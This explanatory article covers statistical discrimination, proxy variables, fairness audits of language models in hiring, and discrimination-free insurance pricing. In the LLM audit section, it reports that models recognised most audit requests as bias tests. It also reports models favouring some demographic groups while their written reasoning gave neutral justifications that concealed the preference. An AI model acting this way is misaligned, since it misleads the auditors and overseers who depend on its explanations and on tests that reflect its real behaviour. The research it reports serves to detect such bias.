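Noise probably explains some of the difference in overall error between men and women. One method gave a lowest achievable error of 10 to 19 per cent for men and 4 to 7 per cent for women. Women's outcomes are easier to predict because so few of the women in the data had high incomes, so their lower error does not mean that the model served them better.

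Chen and colleagues looked for subgroups with large gaps between the error rates for women and men to decide which features to add. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2 per cent of high-earning women and 15.7 per cent of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54.3 and 46.1 per cent. The researchers suggest that the available features may explain pay better for male managers than for female managers, in which case finer job categories could help.

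A developer can estimate variance by retraining the model, but bias and noise are hard to tell apart. Comparing two models on the same data avoids part of this problem, because the noise is the same for both and cancels out. The developer can then estimate the difference in bias even if the noise is unknown.

### Why the split misses label bias

The formula treats the recorded labels as true, and Chen and colleagues state that historical bias in labels is outside the scope of their work. Suppose the labels come from the earlier loan officers, who wrongly refused a fifth of group B's qualified applicants at random, and the bank's features show exactly who is qualified. The best prediction of the officers' decisions is to approve every qualified applicant. Among qualified applicants, this prediction disagrees with the records for 20 per cent of group B and none of group A. The formula would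 count that difference as 20 points of noise, which would be a reason to collect more features. Adding, say, the name of the officer who handled each file might then reduce the noise by helping the model predict which qualified people a prejudiced officer would refuse.

A consistent prejudice is even harder to detect. If the officers refused everyone from certain districts, a model given postcodes could reproduce every decision. Noise, bias, variance and the measured gap would then all be zero, even though the model refused qualified people.

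### Controlling for too little and for too much

Auditors often start from decisions instead of errors. They see, for example, that a bank approves fewer people in group B and want to know whether differences in qualifications explain it. They usually run a regression that compares people with the same values of certain control variables, and the result depends on which variables they choose.

Controlling for too few variables causes *omitted-variable bias*. If loan officers consider payment history, which differs between the groups, but the auditor's data leaves it out, a fair decision can look discriminatory. Controlling for too many causes *included-variable bias*, which can hide discrimination. The standard example is Griggs v. Duke Power, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1971. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees although having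 a diploma had little to do with job performance. An auditor who compared only employees with the same education would have missed the effect of this requirement.

In a simplified version of a model from *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues), half the employees are Black and half are White. Only those with a diploma can be promoted, and their chance of promotion rises evenly with experience from 0 to 100 per cent. If 70 per cent of White and 30 per cent of Black employees have diplomas, and experience is spread the same way in both groups, their promotion rates are 35 and 15 per cent. Controlling for experience alone leaves the 20-point gap unchanged, but controlling for the diploma as well reduces it to zero.

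Included-variable bias is especially serious in an audit of a blind model. The model always makes the same decision for applicants with identical features, so an auditor who controls fully for every feature will find no effect of ethnicity, even if the model refuses everyone from group B's districts.

An earlier paper by the same team, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, proposes *risk-adjusted regression* to avoid both mistakes. It first uses all the available information to estimate each person's risk $\mu$, such as the chance that a pedestrian carries a weapon. It then compares how often members of different groups receive a decision at the same risk:

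$$\ln\frac{P(\text{decision}\mid c,\mu)}{1-P(\text{decision}\mid c,\mu)}=\theta_c+g(\mu)$$

Here $g$ describes how the decision depends on risk, and $\theta_c$ is the remaining difference for group $c$. A postcode or a diploma therefore counts only to the extent that it helps predict risk. The last step checks how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the result.

The team applied this to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44 per cent of the White people they stopped, 57 per cent of the Black people and 58 per cent of the Hispanic people. The team used frisks from the first two years to estimate the risk that someone was carrying a weapon, then applied those estimates to stops in the last two. The table gives the odds of a frisk relative to White people, where 1 means equal odds.

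| Controls | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for risk widened the gap because an estimated 2.7 per cent of the White people officers stopped carried weapons, compared with 1.5 per cent of the Black people and 1.7 per cent of the Hispanic people. Controlling for everything narrowed it because the controls included reasons such as "furtive movements", which correlate with race but hardly predict weapons. Officers also responded little to risk, frisking even the people at lowest risk more than 40 per cent of the time.

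The risk estimates come only from people whom officers chose to frisk, and officers may have noticed things they did not record. The gaps remained even when the team allowed for a hidden factor that tripled the odds both of a frisk and of finding a weapon. The later version gives a more cautious conclusion for precincts where nearly everyone stopped was non-White, because an average error of 0.7 percentage points in the estimated risk could reverse the result there.

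Grossman and colleagues applied the same approach to about 1.5 million stops in California in 2022. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than White people at comparable risk. The team also found search rules that would recover more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial gaps.

Risk adjustment suits weapon searches because a search either finds a weapon or does not. If the outcome were a later arrest, biased policing could distort the estimated risk, and the adjustment would treat part of the discrimination as justified. The method also does not explain why decisions depart from risk, so a bank that found this in its model would still need the four tests.

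### Language models with closed training data

An outsider can run few of these tests on a commercial language model. Developers rarely release the training data, so outsiders can't check the labels, undo a filter or retrain the model. Comparing it with another company's model doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the model, because both differ. Asking the same model again shows how much its answers vary, but not how much they would change if the model were retrained. Outsiders are left with auditing the outputs, usually by submitting applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

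In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real American job postings. GPT-3.5, from 2023, invited only the applicant with a typically White name in 953 pairs and only the one with a typically Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. An earlier field experiment found a slightly smaller gap, 1.6 points, among large US employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models. Most of the later models also favoured women.

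Gao and colleagues suggest that the change came from post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. This is plausible but untested. Models from different years also differ in their training text, filters and size, and only one model in the audit dates from 2023. The gap was 3.01 points in a small model from Meta's Llama family and 0.16 in a larger, newer one, but this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the newer release.

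The wording of the task can also change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in a job advertisement led models to favour non-White candidates, while culturally coded language about "fit" led them to penalise the same groups. Two auditors who each tested only one advertisement could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

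In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five recent models 40,726 requests for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. The audit was precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty in hiring of the size an earlier study had reported, but not in lending or triage. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic effect they measured. Yet one of the five models, Qwen3.5-397B, had favoured Black names by about one point in Gao's audit.

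When candidates for a ranking differed only in name, the models always ranked them equal. When asked what the request was for, they described a fairness or bias test in 89 per cent of their answers. But they also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties do not prove a hidden preference. In another part of the audit, new wording changed the ratings of Black applicants by 0.01 points on a five-point scale when the same applications were compared. It had seemed to lower them by 0.32 points because the groups had received different applications.

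More realistic tasks can reveal bias that simple ones miss. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias when they gave models a plain hiring task and told them not to discriminate. They then added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, and wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White and female over male candidates. The models' written reasoning contained neutral justifications and did not reveal the preference.

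Karvonen and Marks also studied the internal activations of models whose weights are public. These are the numbers a model computes while reading. They averaged the activations over texts about Black people and over texts about White people, and the difference between the averages gave a direction associated with race. For each new résumé, they shifted the activations to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for gender. This usually cut the gaps to below 1 point and always to below 2.5. It also reduced a preference that appeared when anonymous résumés mentioned a historically Black college, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college.

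Changing the internal signal changed the model's decisions, which is stronger evidence than an audit of outputs can provide. It shows that the model used the information in that signal, but the preference for certain groups could have come from the original text, the way developers filtered it, or the people who rated the model's answers. To test whether the preference came from post-training, the stage that uses those ratings, a developer could run the same audit on copies of the model saved before and after that stage.

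## Why leaving out residence and other proxies does not remove discrimination

Language models in Karvonen and Marks's experiment apparently inferred race from the name of a college, although the résumés didn't include applicants' names. Similarly, if a bank deletes ethnicity from a model's data, residence still reveals much of it. If the bank also deletes residence, other features may reveal both.

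### What an address reveals

Redlining exploited the link between address and ethnicity in segregated cities. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) explains that businesses denied services to everyone in neighbourhoods they considered risky because of the residents' race or ethnicity. Address is also linked to class, because rents and house prices sort people by income.

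How well an address predicts race depends on the district. In Boston in 2016, 85 per cent of Mattapan's residents were African American, while Roxbury was 59 per cent Black and 15 per cent white. US lenders rarely have applicants' race on file, so they often estimate it from surname and neighbourhood, as Sharma (2026) explains in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*.

*Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) reports that the retailer Staples based its online prices on how close customers lived to competitors' stores. Low-income customers often lived further from those stores, so they paid more, even though the pricing rule did not use income.

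### Amazon's same-day delivery areas

In April 2016 the Bloomberg journalists David Ingold and Spencer Soper examined where Amazon offered free same-day delivery to members of Prime, its paid subscription. Amazon had launched the service in 27 US markets. According to Retail Dive, the investigation found that the service excluded some minority neighbourhoods in New York, Boston, Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington. MIT Technology Review (2016) reported that in the last four cities, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service. Fortune (2016) noted that in Boston, Amazon excluded Roxbury but served the ZIP codes on all sides of it.

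Amazon denied using race. Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016) lists the company's criteria: the concentration of Prime members, the distance to its warehouses, and whether it could find delivery partners. Distance can hardly explain the exclusion of Roxbury, since Amazon delivered to places all around it. The concentration of members is a more likely reason. Ingold and Soper observed that in some cities most members lived in predominantly white areas. Using this criterion could also keep membership low in excluded areas, because people there have less reason to pay for a subscription that gives them slower delivery.

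Ethnicity did not fully determine where Amazon offered same-day delivery, however. *Amazon offers same-day delivery to every Boston neighborhood, except Roxbury* (2016) reports that the company served Mattapan, as well as Lawrence and Chelsea, two nearby communities where minorities form the majority. This is evidence against a deliberate policy of avoiding Black neighbourhoods, but it does not rule out indirect discrimination, which requires no such intent.

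Amazon soon promised to extend the service to Roxbury, the Bronx and Chicago's South Side, and to cover every ZIP code when it entered new markets. De-Arteaga and colleagues present the case as algorithmic bias, but Amazon may have used a simple business rule instead of a trained model. Either way, deleting race from the data could not have helped, because Amazon said it had not used race. The company could not delete residence either, because a delivery service has to know where its customers live.

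In 2024 Washington, D.C., sued Amazon over ordinary Prime deliveries to two ZIP codes that an ABC News report, *Lawsuit*, describes as predominantly Black. According to city figures in Justia's *D.C. Sues Amazon for Consumer Protection Violations*, after Amazon switched to outside carriers there, Prime members received 24 per cent of packages within two days in 2023, compared with about 75 per cent elsewhere in Washington. Amazon said it was protecting its drivers. In October 2026 it agreed to pay $8.25 million, according to Rajaee (2026), in *Amazon to pay $8.25M to settle DC lawsuit over Prime deliveries*. The city had accused Amazon of hiding the exclusion from customers, not of racial discrimination, so the settlement did not resolve whether the exclusion was justified.

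### Rebuilding a deleted feature

A bank can delete postcode from its model, but the remaining features may still indicate which group an applicant belongs to. Researchers call this *redundant encoding*. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and the bank keeps five yes-or-no features, such as whether an applicant rents or uses a particular branch. For each feature, the answer is yes for 70 per cent of group B and 30 per cent of group A. One yes raises the chance that an applicant belongs to group B from 50 to 70 per cent. If the features are independent within each group, every yes multiplies the odds by 7/3, so five yeses give odds of 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6 per cent. Real features overlap, so each additional yes would add less evidence.

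Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, found a strong proxy for race in data on 1,994 US communities. They removed the variables that directly measured race, along with incomplete ones, and trained a linear regression on the remaining 90 to predict violent crime. They measured a proxy's association with race by its squared correlation with the difference between a community's Black and white population shares. The best single variable had an association of 0.73, while a weighted combination of 58 reached 0.85. Exempting any one variable from the search made little difference, because related variables still formed a proxy nearly as strong.

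The model's predictions had an association with race of 0.65, compared with 0.48 for the recorded crime rates. This difference does not prove Yeom and colleagues' conclusion that the model amplified the bias. Predictions leave out the variation in crime that the features cannot explain, and this alone strengthens their correlation with race. If the features fully captured racial make-up and the model explained 74 per cent of the variation in crime, the association would increase from 0.48 to 0.65 even if predicted crime rose no more steeply with race than recorded crime did.

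Redundant encoding is not inevitable. Yeom and colleagues also imitated a model that Chicago's police used to estimate a person's risk of involvement in a shooting, which had only eight inputs, such as age, gang membership and previous arrests for violent offences. No component that appreciably influenced the score had an association with race above about 0.04. Data on whole communities also tend to give stronger correlations than data on individuals, because averages smooth out personal differences. A bank therefore has to measure how strong the proxies are in its own data.

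### How much of a past penalty a blind model keeps

Proxies do most harm when the labels contain a penalty against one group. Suppose past salaries $y$ depended on years of education $x$ and on group membership $s$, which is 1 for the penalised group and 0 for everyone else:

$$y=b_0+b_1x+\beta s$$

An analyst who leaves out $s$ and fits a line by least squares gets a slope equal to $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)/\mathrm{Var}(x)$. Substituting the equation for $y$ gives

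$$\hat b_1=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,\,b_0+b_1x+\beta s)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}=b_1+\beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

The last term is omitted-variable bias, which can distort an auditor's regression and here distorts the model itself. *Fairness-aware machine learning* stresses that this bias does not shrink with more data. It disappears only if there was no penalty ($\beta=0$) or if education is uncorrelated with group membership.

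Now let the groups be the same size, with $b_1=2$ and $\beta=-5$. The penalised group has 12 years of education on average and the other group has 14, with a variance of 3 within each. The covariance of $x$ and $s$ is then $\tfrac14(12-14)=-0.5$. The variance of $x$ is the 3 within the groups plus $\tfrac14(14-12)^2=1$ between them, or 4. The fitted slope is

$$2+(-5)\times\frac{-0.5}{4}=2.625$$

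With $b_0=0$, the average salaries are as follows.

| | Penalised group | Other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past salaries | 19 | 28 | 9 |
| Blind model | 20.875 | 26.125 | 5.25 |
| Education alone | 24 | 28 | 4 |

The blind model keeps 1.25 points of the 5-point penalty. Group membership is not an input, but the model gives education too much weight because low education partly indicates membership of the penalised group. Fitting the model with $s$ and then neutralising that term would leave a gap of 4.

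The share of the penalty that remains is 1.25/5, or 25 per cent, which equals the squared correlation between education and group membership. In a linear model with many features, the share equals the squared correlation between group membership and the combination of features that best predicts it. Suppose adding residence raises this squared correlation from 0.25 to 0.60, although residence has no effect of its own on salaries. The model then keeps 3 points of the penalty, and the gap is 7. Deleting residence reduces the gap to 5.25, a real improvement but still above 4. At an association of 0.85, the figure Yeom and colleagues found in their community data, a blind model would keep 85 per cent of the penalty.

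*Fairness-aware machine learning* illustrates the bias with ten invented employees. Each year of education adds 100 to their monthly salary, and immigrants earn 500 less than natives with the same education. A line fitted without ethnicity adds 128 for each year of education. It predicts 730 for a native with one year of education, who earns 1,100, and 1,882 for an immigrant with ten years, who earns 1,500. The model therefore applies part of the immigrants' penalty to natives with little education.

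In the paper's example, a model that leaves out ethnicity discriminates less than the employers did, but more than a fair model would. The average gap between natives and immigrants is 760 in the data, 333 in the model without ethnicity and 260 if only education counts. This supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that leaving out ethnicity is likely to amplify discrimination.

The calculation also assumes that $\beta$ measures discrimination. If natives had more work experience and the data did not record it, part of the 500 could reflect that experience. The formula would be the same, but an employer could reasonably object to calling the whole difference discrimination.

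### What counts as a proxy

Researchers disagree about what makes a feature a proxy. The simplest definition is association, by which postcode is a proxy for ethnicity if it helps to predict a person's ethnicity. Tschantz (2022) surveys the competing definitions in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* and warns that so many features meet the association standard that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and accuse almost any of them. Association is better understood as a matter of degree.

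*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines a proxy as something that is caused by the protected characteristic and should not affect the decision. Residence is a proxy for ethnicity if landlords turn people away because of their ethnicity. It may not be one if ethnicity and residence merely have a common cause, such as where a person's parents came from, even though it would predict ethnicity equally well.

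Under the causal definition, Kilbertus and colleagues prove that leaving out a proxy avoids proxy discrimination if the proxy does not influence any of the remaining features. Residence often influences other features, such as savings. Suppose that living in a district one point wealthier raises a family's savings by 0.5 points, and the model gives savings a weight of 0.4. With residence deleted, moving to the wealthier district still raises the family's score by 0.2. To cancel this effect, the model would need residence as an input with a weight of −0.2. This calculation is correct only if its causal assumptions are, and the data cannot fully test them.

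*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* identifies *proxy use* inside a model by looking for an intermediate step in the calculation that closely matches the protected characteristic and also influences the result. Suppose a bank serves four equally large ZIP codes, two entirely white and two entirely Black, and half the residents of each want a loan. The table adapts the paper's examples.

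| Who gets a loan offer | White residents with an offer (%) | Black residents with an offer (%) | Does the rule use race through ZIP code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the two white ZIP codes | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Everyone in one white and one Black ZIP code | 50 | 50 | No |
| People who want a loan in the white ZIP codes, and people who do not want one in the Black ZIP codes | 50 | 50 | Yes |

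ZIP code identifies everyone's race perfectly, so it has the same capacity to reveal race under all three rules. The rules differ in whether they use that capacity. The last rule has no approval gap, but no Black resident who wants a loan gets an offer. An auditor who looked only at overall offer rates would miss this, and one who looked only at this capacity would wrongly object to the rule in the middle row.

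Tschantz says a feature must have capacity to be a proxy, and that proxy discrimination generally also requires use. Other elements strengthen the case, such as unequal results, or a model that uses the proxy because it has no access to the protected characteristic. Tschantz concludes that no single definition is correct, and that the term covers a group of related concerns.

The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define proxy discrimination more narrowly, as using a feature that predicts an outcome because it indicates a protected trait. Weerts and colleagues explain this definition with two examples. Women tend to drive more safely than men, so an insurer's model may use part-time work to predict claims because it indicates sex. This is proxy discrimination. A hiring model that rewards a wide vocabulary may disadvantage religious applicants if education both widens vocabulary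 and weakens religious belief. This would be another form of indirect discrimination, because vocabulary predicts performance by reflecting education, not religion. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, since the employer could measure education directly. But it is hard to apply to residence, which may predict repayment through ethnicity, local wages and many other routes.

A proxy may also work only in combination with other facts. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, found that all applicants who were single and borrowing for a car in their version of the German credit data were male. An explanation that mentions only marital status and the purpose of the loan can therefore apply only to men. This shows how a neutral explanation can conceal sex, but it is weak evidence about real lending because the dataset does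 not reliably record sex.

### A test for proxies and an alternative to deletion

In November 2026, Sharma proposed a way to detect features with high proxy capacity and reduce that capacity without deleting the features. Sharma works for Upstart, a US company that runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research, has a commercial interest in the methods, and has applied for patents on some of them.

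The test divides a feature's values into regions and finds the region with the largest share of people from the protected group. The feature counts as a proxy if that share reaches a threshold $T$. A threshold of 95 per cent for every group would make proxies for small groups hard to detect. For a group that makes up half the population, a region would reach it if its values were 19 times as common among members as among other people. For a group that makes up 3 per cent, they would have to be 614 times as common. Sharma instead fixes this ratio, $B$, and calculates the threshold from the group's overall share $\pi$:

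$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

In a city with a 20 per cent Black population ($\pi=0.2$), setting $B=19$ gives a threshold of 83 per cent. A district like Mattapan would pass that threshold and make residence a proxy, but a district like Roxbury would not. With $B=3$, the threshold falls to 43 per cent and either district would be enough. Under this method, the lender chooses $B$ and has an interest in setting it high.

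Looking for the most revealing region can find proxies that an average measure such as correlation understates. In one synthetic example, members of the group made up 78 per cent of one region, but the feature's correlation with group membership was only 0.02. In the Adult data, a common average measure rated birth in the United States as more informative than birth in China, India or Vietnam about whether a person was Asian or Pacific Islander, whereas Sharma's test flagged the three Asian countries.

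The method reduces a feature's capacity by adding a correction to each person's value for that feature. A separate model calculates the correction from the person's other features. The developer needs data on the protected characteristic to train this model, but not to run it. In synthetic tests, the correction reduced the largest share by 35 to 72 per cent. When the proxy strongly predicted the outcome, adjusting it kept 68 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that deleting it would have lost.

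Sharma also used 2018 census data to predict which Californians had high incomes. Among people without a high school diploma, the share in the census category "some other race" was high enough to make schooling a proxy at $B=3$. Deleting schooling lowered the model's probability of ranking a random high earner above a random low earner from 0.896 to 0.887. The table shows the alternatives, with corrections calculated by a neural network.

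| Version of schooling | Largest share of the group in any region (%) | Accuracy gain over deletion that remains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29 | 100 |
| Light correction | 24 | 89 |
| Medium correction | 16 | 77 |
| Strong correction | 14 | 51 |
| Random noise added | 26 | 11 |
| Deleted | 11 | 0 |

The medium correction removes most of the excess capacity and keeps most of the accuracy. But these figures are for schooling alone, and the income model also receives the features used to calculate the correction. A flexible enough model could calculate the correction and subtract it to recover the original value, so the features together contain as much information about the group as before. The experiments also do not show that the method reduces discrimination, because they measure proxy capacity and accuracy rather than gaps in the model's decisions.

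Sharma acknowledges that several features can each pass the test and still reveal the group together, as Yeom and colleagues found with their 58 variables. The test also fails for ZIP code if a lender estimates applicants' race from their neighbourhood, because it then compares residence with an estimate based on residence. This is a serious limitation for US lenders, who often have no better data on race.

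### The case for removal

An inspector needs only the list of inputs to confirm that a model does not use postcode, but needs statistical tests and data on ethnicity to confirm that a model has neutralised it. Deleting postcode is also simpler for a bank, which does not have to decide which causal theory or threshold is right.

Removing proxies also prevents the crudest abuses. The program at St George's could not have applied its racial penalty without applicants' surnames and places of birth. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe how a lender could deliberately exclude minority applicants by judging them on their neighbourhood and ignoring their credit history. A rule against using residence would block this tactic.

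Deleting proxies may reduce accuracy only slightly, as in the California experiment, and it can narrow a gap without closing it. In the salary example, removing residence cut the gap from 7 to 5.25. Narrowing the gap further usually means deleting more features. Ceccon's team had to remove most of the features in the Adult data before the rest contained little information about gender. A bank that did the same would lose much of its evidence about who can repay, including evidence in favour of qualified applicants from group B.

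A bank that deletes residence from its model should still measure the approval gap and, where it can, the opportunity gap. To do so, it must know or estimate its applicants' ethnicity, and the usual method of estimating ethnicity in US lending relies partly on applicants' addresses.

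## Including residence and protected characteristics explicitly

A bank that measures its approval gap already knows or estimates its applicants' ethnicity. It could also include ethnicity and residence in the model's training data to measure and control the effect of each. People who argue about this practice, called explicit inclusion, often have different uses of it in mind.

### Three uses for the same data

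The most cautious use of protected characteristics is auditing. For example, a bank can keep ethnicity in a separate file that its model never receives, and analysts open the file only to compare how the model treats each group.

The bank can also include ethnicity when training the model, so that the model estimates separate effects for ethnicity and residence. The bank then scores every applicant as if they all had the same ethnicity, or an average one, so two applicants who differ only in ethnicity get the same score.

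A bolder use is to let ethnicity affect the decision itself, by changing an applicant's score or the threshold the applicant has to reach.

An argument for one use of a protected characteristic does not automatically support another. Prince and Schwarcz's remedies for proxy discrimination include compulsory collection of data on protected groups and, separately, models that isolate the predictive power of acceptable features. *Fairness-aware machine learning* holds that the final model should not use the protected characteristic, but that the training process has to, because otherwise nobody can tell which part of a gap is justified.

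### What a model gains from residence

Suppose the homes in one district often flood. A home insurer whose model includes residence can charge everyone there more, whatever their ethnicity. If the insurer removes residence, the model will infer part of the flood risk from other features that are common in the district, such as old houses. The insurer will then also charge more for old houses elsewhere, including those on hills that are unlikely to flood.

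Including residence also makes its effect visible. An auditor can change only the postcode on an application and see how much the price changes. If residence is left out, its effect can spread over a dozen other features, where it is much harder to find or limit. Deleting those features as well is rarely practical. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, which deals with race in American law, argues that a model without any correlates of race is unlikely to work, because nearly all inputs correlate with it.

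This is a good argument for including residence only if the model's residence effect is local. If a model receives residence but not ethnicity, its residence effect can include the effect of ethnicity.

### Discrimination-free pricing

Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of customers in two areas. A customer from either group costs 20 more in the second area than in the first, and in both areas members of group 2 cost 40 more than members of group 1.

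| | First area | Second area |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, group 1 | 100 | 120 |
| Average cost, group 2 | 140 | 160 |
| Group 2's share of customers | 20% | 80% |
| Price based on residence alone | 108 | 152 |
| Price using overall group shares | 120 | 140 |

A model that receives only residence sets each person's price at the average cost in their area. The average is $0.8\times100+0.2\times140=108$ in the first area and 152 in the second. The difference is 44, although moving from one area to the other adds only 20 to anyone's cost. The other 24 comes from the difference in ethnic make-up between the areas.

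To remove it, the insurer estimates the cost for each combination of area and group, then averages the two groups' costs within each area, weighting each group by its 50 per cent share of all customers. The resulting costs for the two areas are 120 and 140, and only the true area difference remains.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, put this method on a general footing. Let $Y$ be the cost, $X$ the permitted features and $D$ the protected characteristics. They define three prices:

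$$\text{best-estimate price: }\mu(x,d)=E[Y\mid X=x,D=d]$$

$$\text{unawareness price: }\mu(x)=\sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d\mid x)$$

$$\text{discrimination-free price: }h(x)=\sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d)$$

The unawareness price comes from a model that does not use the protected characteristic. It weights each group's expected cost $\mu(x,d)$ by $P(d\mid x)$, the group's share among people with the same features, so those features act as a proxy for the customer's group. The discrimination-free price uses the same weights $P(d)$ for everybody. The insurer needs data on the protected characteristic to estimate $\mu(x,d)$, but does not need to know a new customer's group.

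An earlier paper, *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011), proposed a method to eliminate proxy effects from variables such as zip codes and tested it on data from a US system for profiling unemployed workers. The method kept more predictive accuracy than banning the contentious variables outright. Lindholm and colleagues describe this procedure as essentially the same as theirs, but they added a justification from probability theory and a correction for the insurer's total income.

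### When smoking stands in for sex

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the method with invented health insurance data in which 85 per cent of smokers are women, compared with 30 per cent of non-smokers. The table gives claims per 100 customers.

| | Women | Men | Blind price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 24.1 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 20.0 |
| Non-smokers | 21.4 | 15.9 | 17.6 | 18.4 |

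Smoking adds 2.7 claims per 100 among women and 0.7 among men. The blind surcharge for smoking is 5.3 because it includes part of women's higher claim rate. The discrimination-free surcharge is 1.6.

In a larger simulation with 100,000 customers, the same team trained neural networks to predict several kinds of claim, including childbirth claims. Networks that were not given customers' sex charged smokers more for childbirth claims, because smokers were more often women.

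The adjustment can also raise a feature's price. If most smokers were men, who cost less to insure, a blind model would understate the cost of smoking, so the discrimination-free price for smokers would be higher than the blind one.

In the small example, the discrimination-free prices bring in 110.8 units against claims of 112. The insurer can correct this by adding the same amount to every price, raising all prices by the same percentage, or changing the weights. Giving women a weight of 48.3 per cent instead of their actual 44.8 per cent closes the shortfall. In the two-area example, the prices need no correction because the group difference is the same in both areas, and both sets of prices average 130.

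The choice of weights can also matter for fairness. With weights of 70 and 30 per cent, the two-area prices would be 112 and 132, still 20 apart. But the smoking surcharge could range from 0.7 to 2.7 claims per 100, depending on the weight given to women. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, point out that a regulator may care about an insurer's prospective customers, whose make-up can differ from that of its present ones. Changing the reference population changes the measured effect on each group.

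*Discrimination-free* has a narrow meaning here. In the two-area example, members of group 2 pay 26.4 more on average than members of group 1 under the blind prices and 12 more under the discrimination-free prices. The remaining difference of 12 arises because more members of group 2 live in the area that costs more to insure. The formula cannot determine whether that difference is justified, because the answer depends on why the area costs more. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the natural price fails all three of the most popular group fairness criteria, although it involves no proxy discrimination.

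*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) compares discrimination-free pricing with an alternative that limits how sensitive the price is to the protected characteristic. In its example, where men cost more than women, the alternative price rises with a customer's riskiness until it exceeds the best-estimate price for men. The discrimination-free price cannot exceed the best-estimate price for men because it is an average of the best-estimate prices for men and women.

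### Train, then mask

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, apply a similar idea to yes-or-no decisions. Their algorithm, train-then-mask, has three steps:

1. Train the most accurate model available, with the protected characteristic included.
2. Set that characteristic to the same value for everybody, for example by scoring all applicants as women.
3. Add one constant to all the scores, chosen to make the decisions as accurate as possible on separate validation data.

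Ghili and colleagues look for proxies by comparing rankings within a group. If a model that includes gender ranks one woman above another and a model without it reverses the order, the second model has probably changed the weights of other features to make up for the missing one. They call such reversals latent discrimination.

They tested the algorithm on three standard datasets. The table shows accuracy and the approval gap for support vector machines, averaged over ten runs.

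| Dataset and characteristic | Full model: accuracy (%), gap (points) | Blind model | Train-then-mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 82.5, 17.0 | 82.4, 16.3 | 82.3, 9.2 |
| German, age | 75, 26 | 73, 23 | 74, 19 |
| Compas, race | 76.8, 35 | 76.5, 22 | 76.6, 20 |

Masking narrowed the gap more than deletion did in all three datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement is large only in the Adult data. Masking both sex and race in that dataset left a gap between the sexes of 8.3 points, compared with 17.0 when the team deleted both. The German data cover just 1,000 people, so a difference of 4 points there is weak evidence.

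On the Adult dataset, masking narrowed the gap between men and women mostly by reducing favourable predictions for men. The share of men whom the model classified as high earners fell from 24.3 to 18.8 per cent, while the share of women rose from 8.0 to 9.6 per cent.

Latent discrimination fell to zero in all three datasets, but this follows from the definition. A support vector machine of this kind adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so fixing one feature cannot change the order within a group. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and masking reduced their share of reversed pairs only from 8.3 to 5.8 per cent in the Adult data and from 32.5 to 26.4 per cent in the German data.

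Train-then-mask has a clear advantage over methods that equalise approval rates. Ghili and colleagues describe a hypothetical college that admits three of four applicants from a protected group and two of four others. The college still discriminates, because it rejects a member of the protected group and admits someone outside it with the same test score and activities. The group has a higher admission rate only because its scores are higher. Equalising admission rates would make things worse for the group. Train-then-mask controls for group membership, which exposes the penalty and removes it.

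### Letting group membership affect the decision

Neutralising does not help when a feature means different things in different groups. In the earlier bank example, a longer credit history predicts repayment for people who grew up in the country but not for recent immigrants, who make up a tenth of borrowers. Averaging the two slopes by group share gives 0.9, which is still wrong for immigrants. Masking everybody as a native would be worse, since immigrants would then get a slope of 1.

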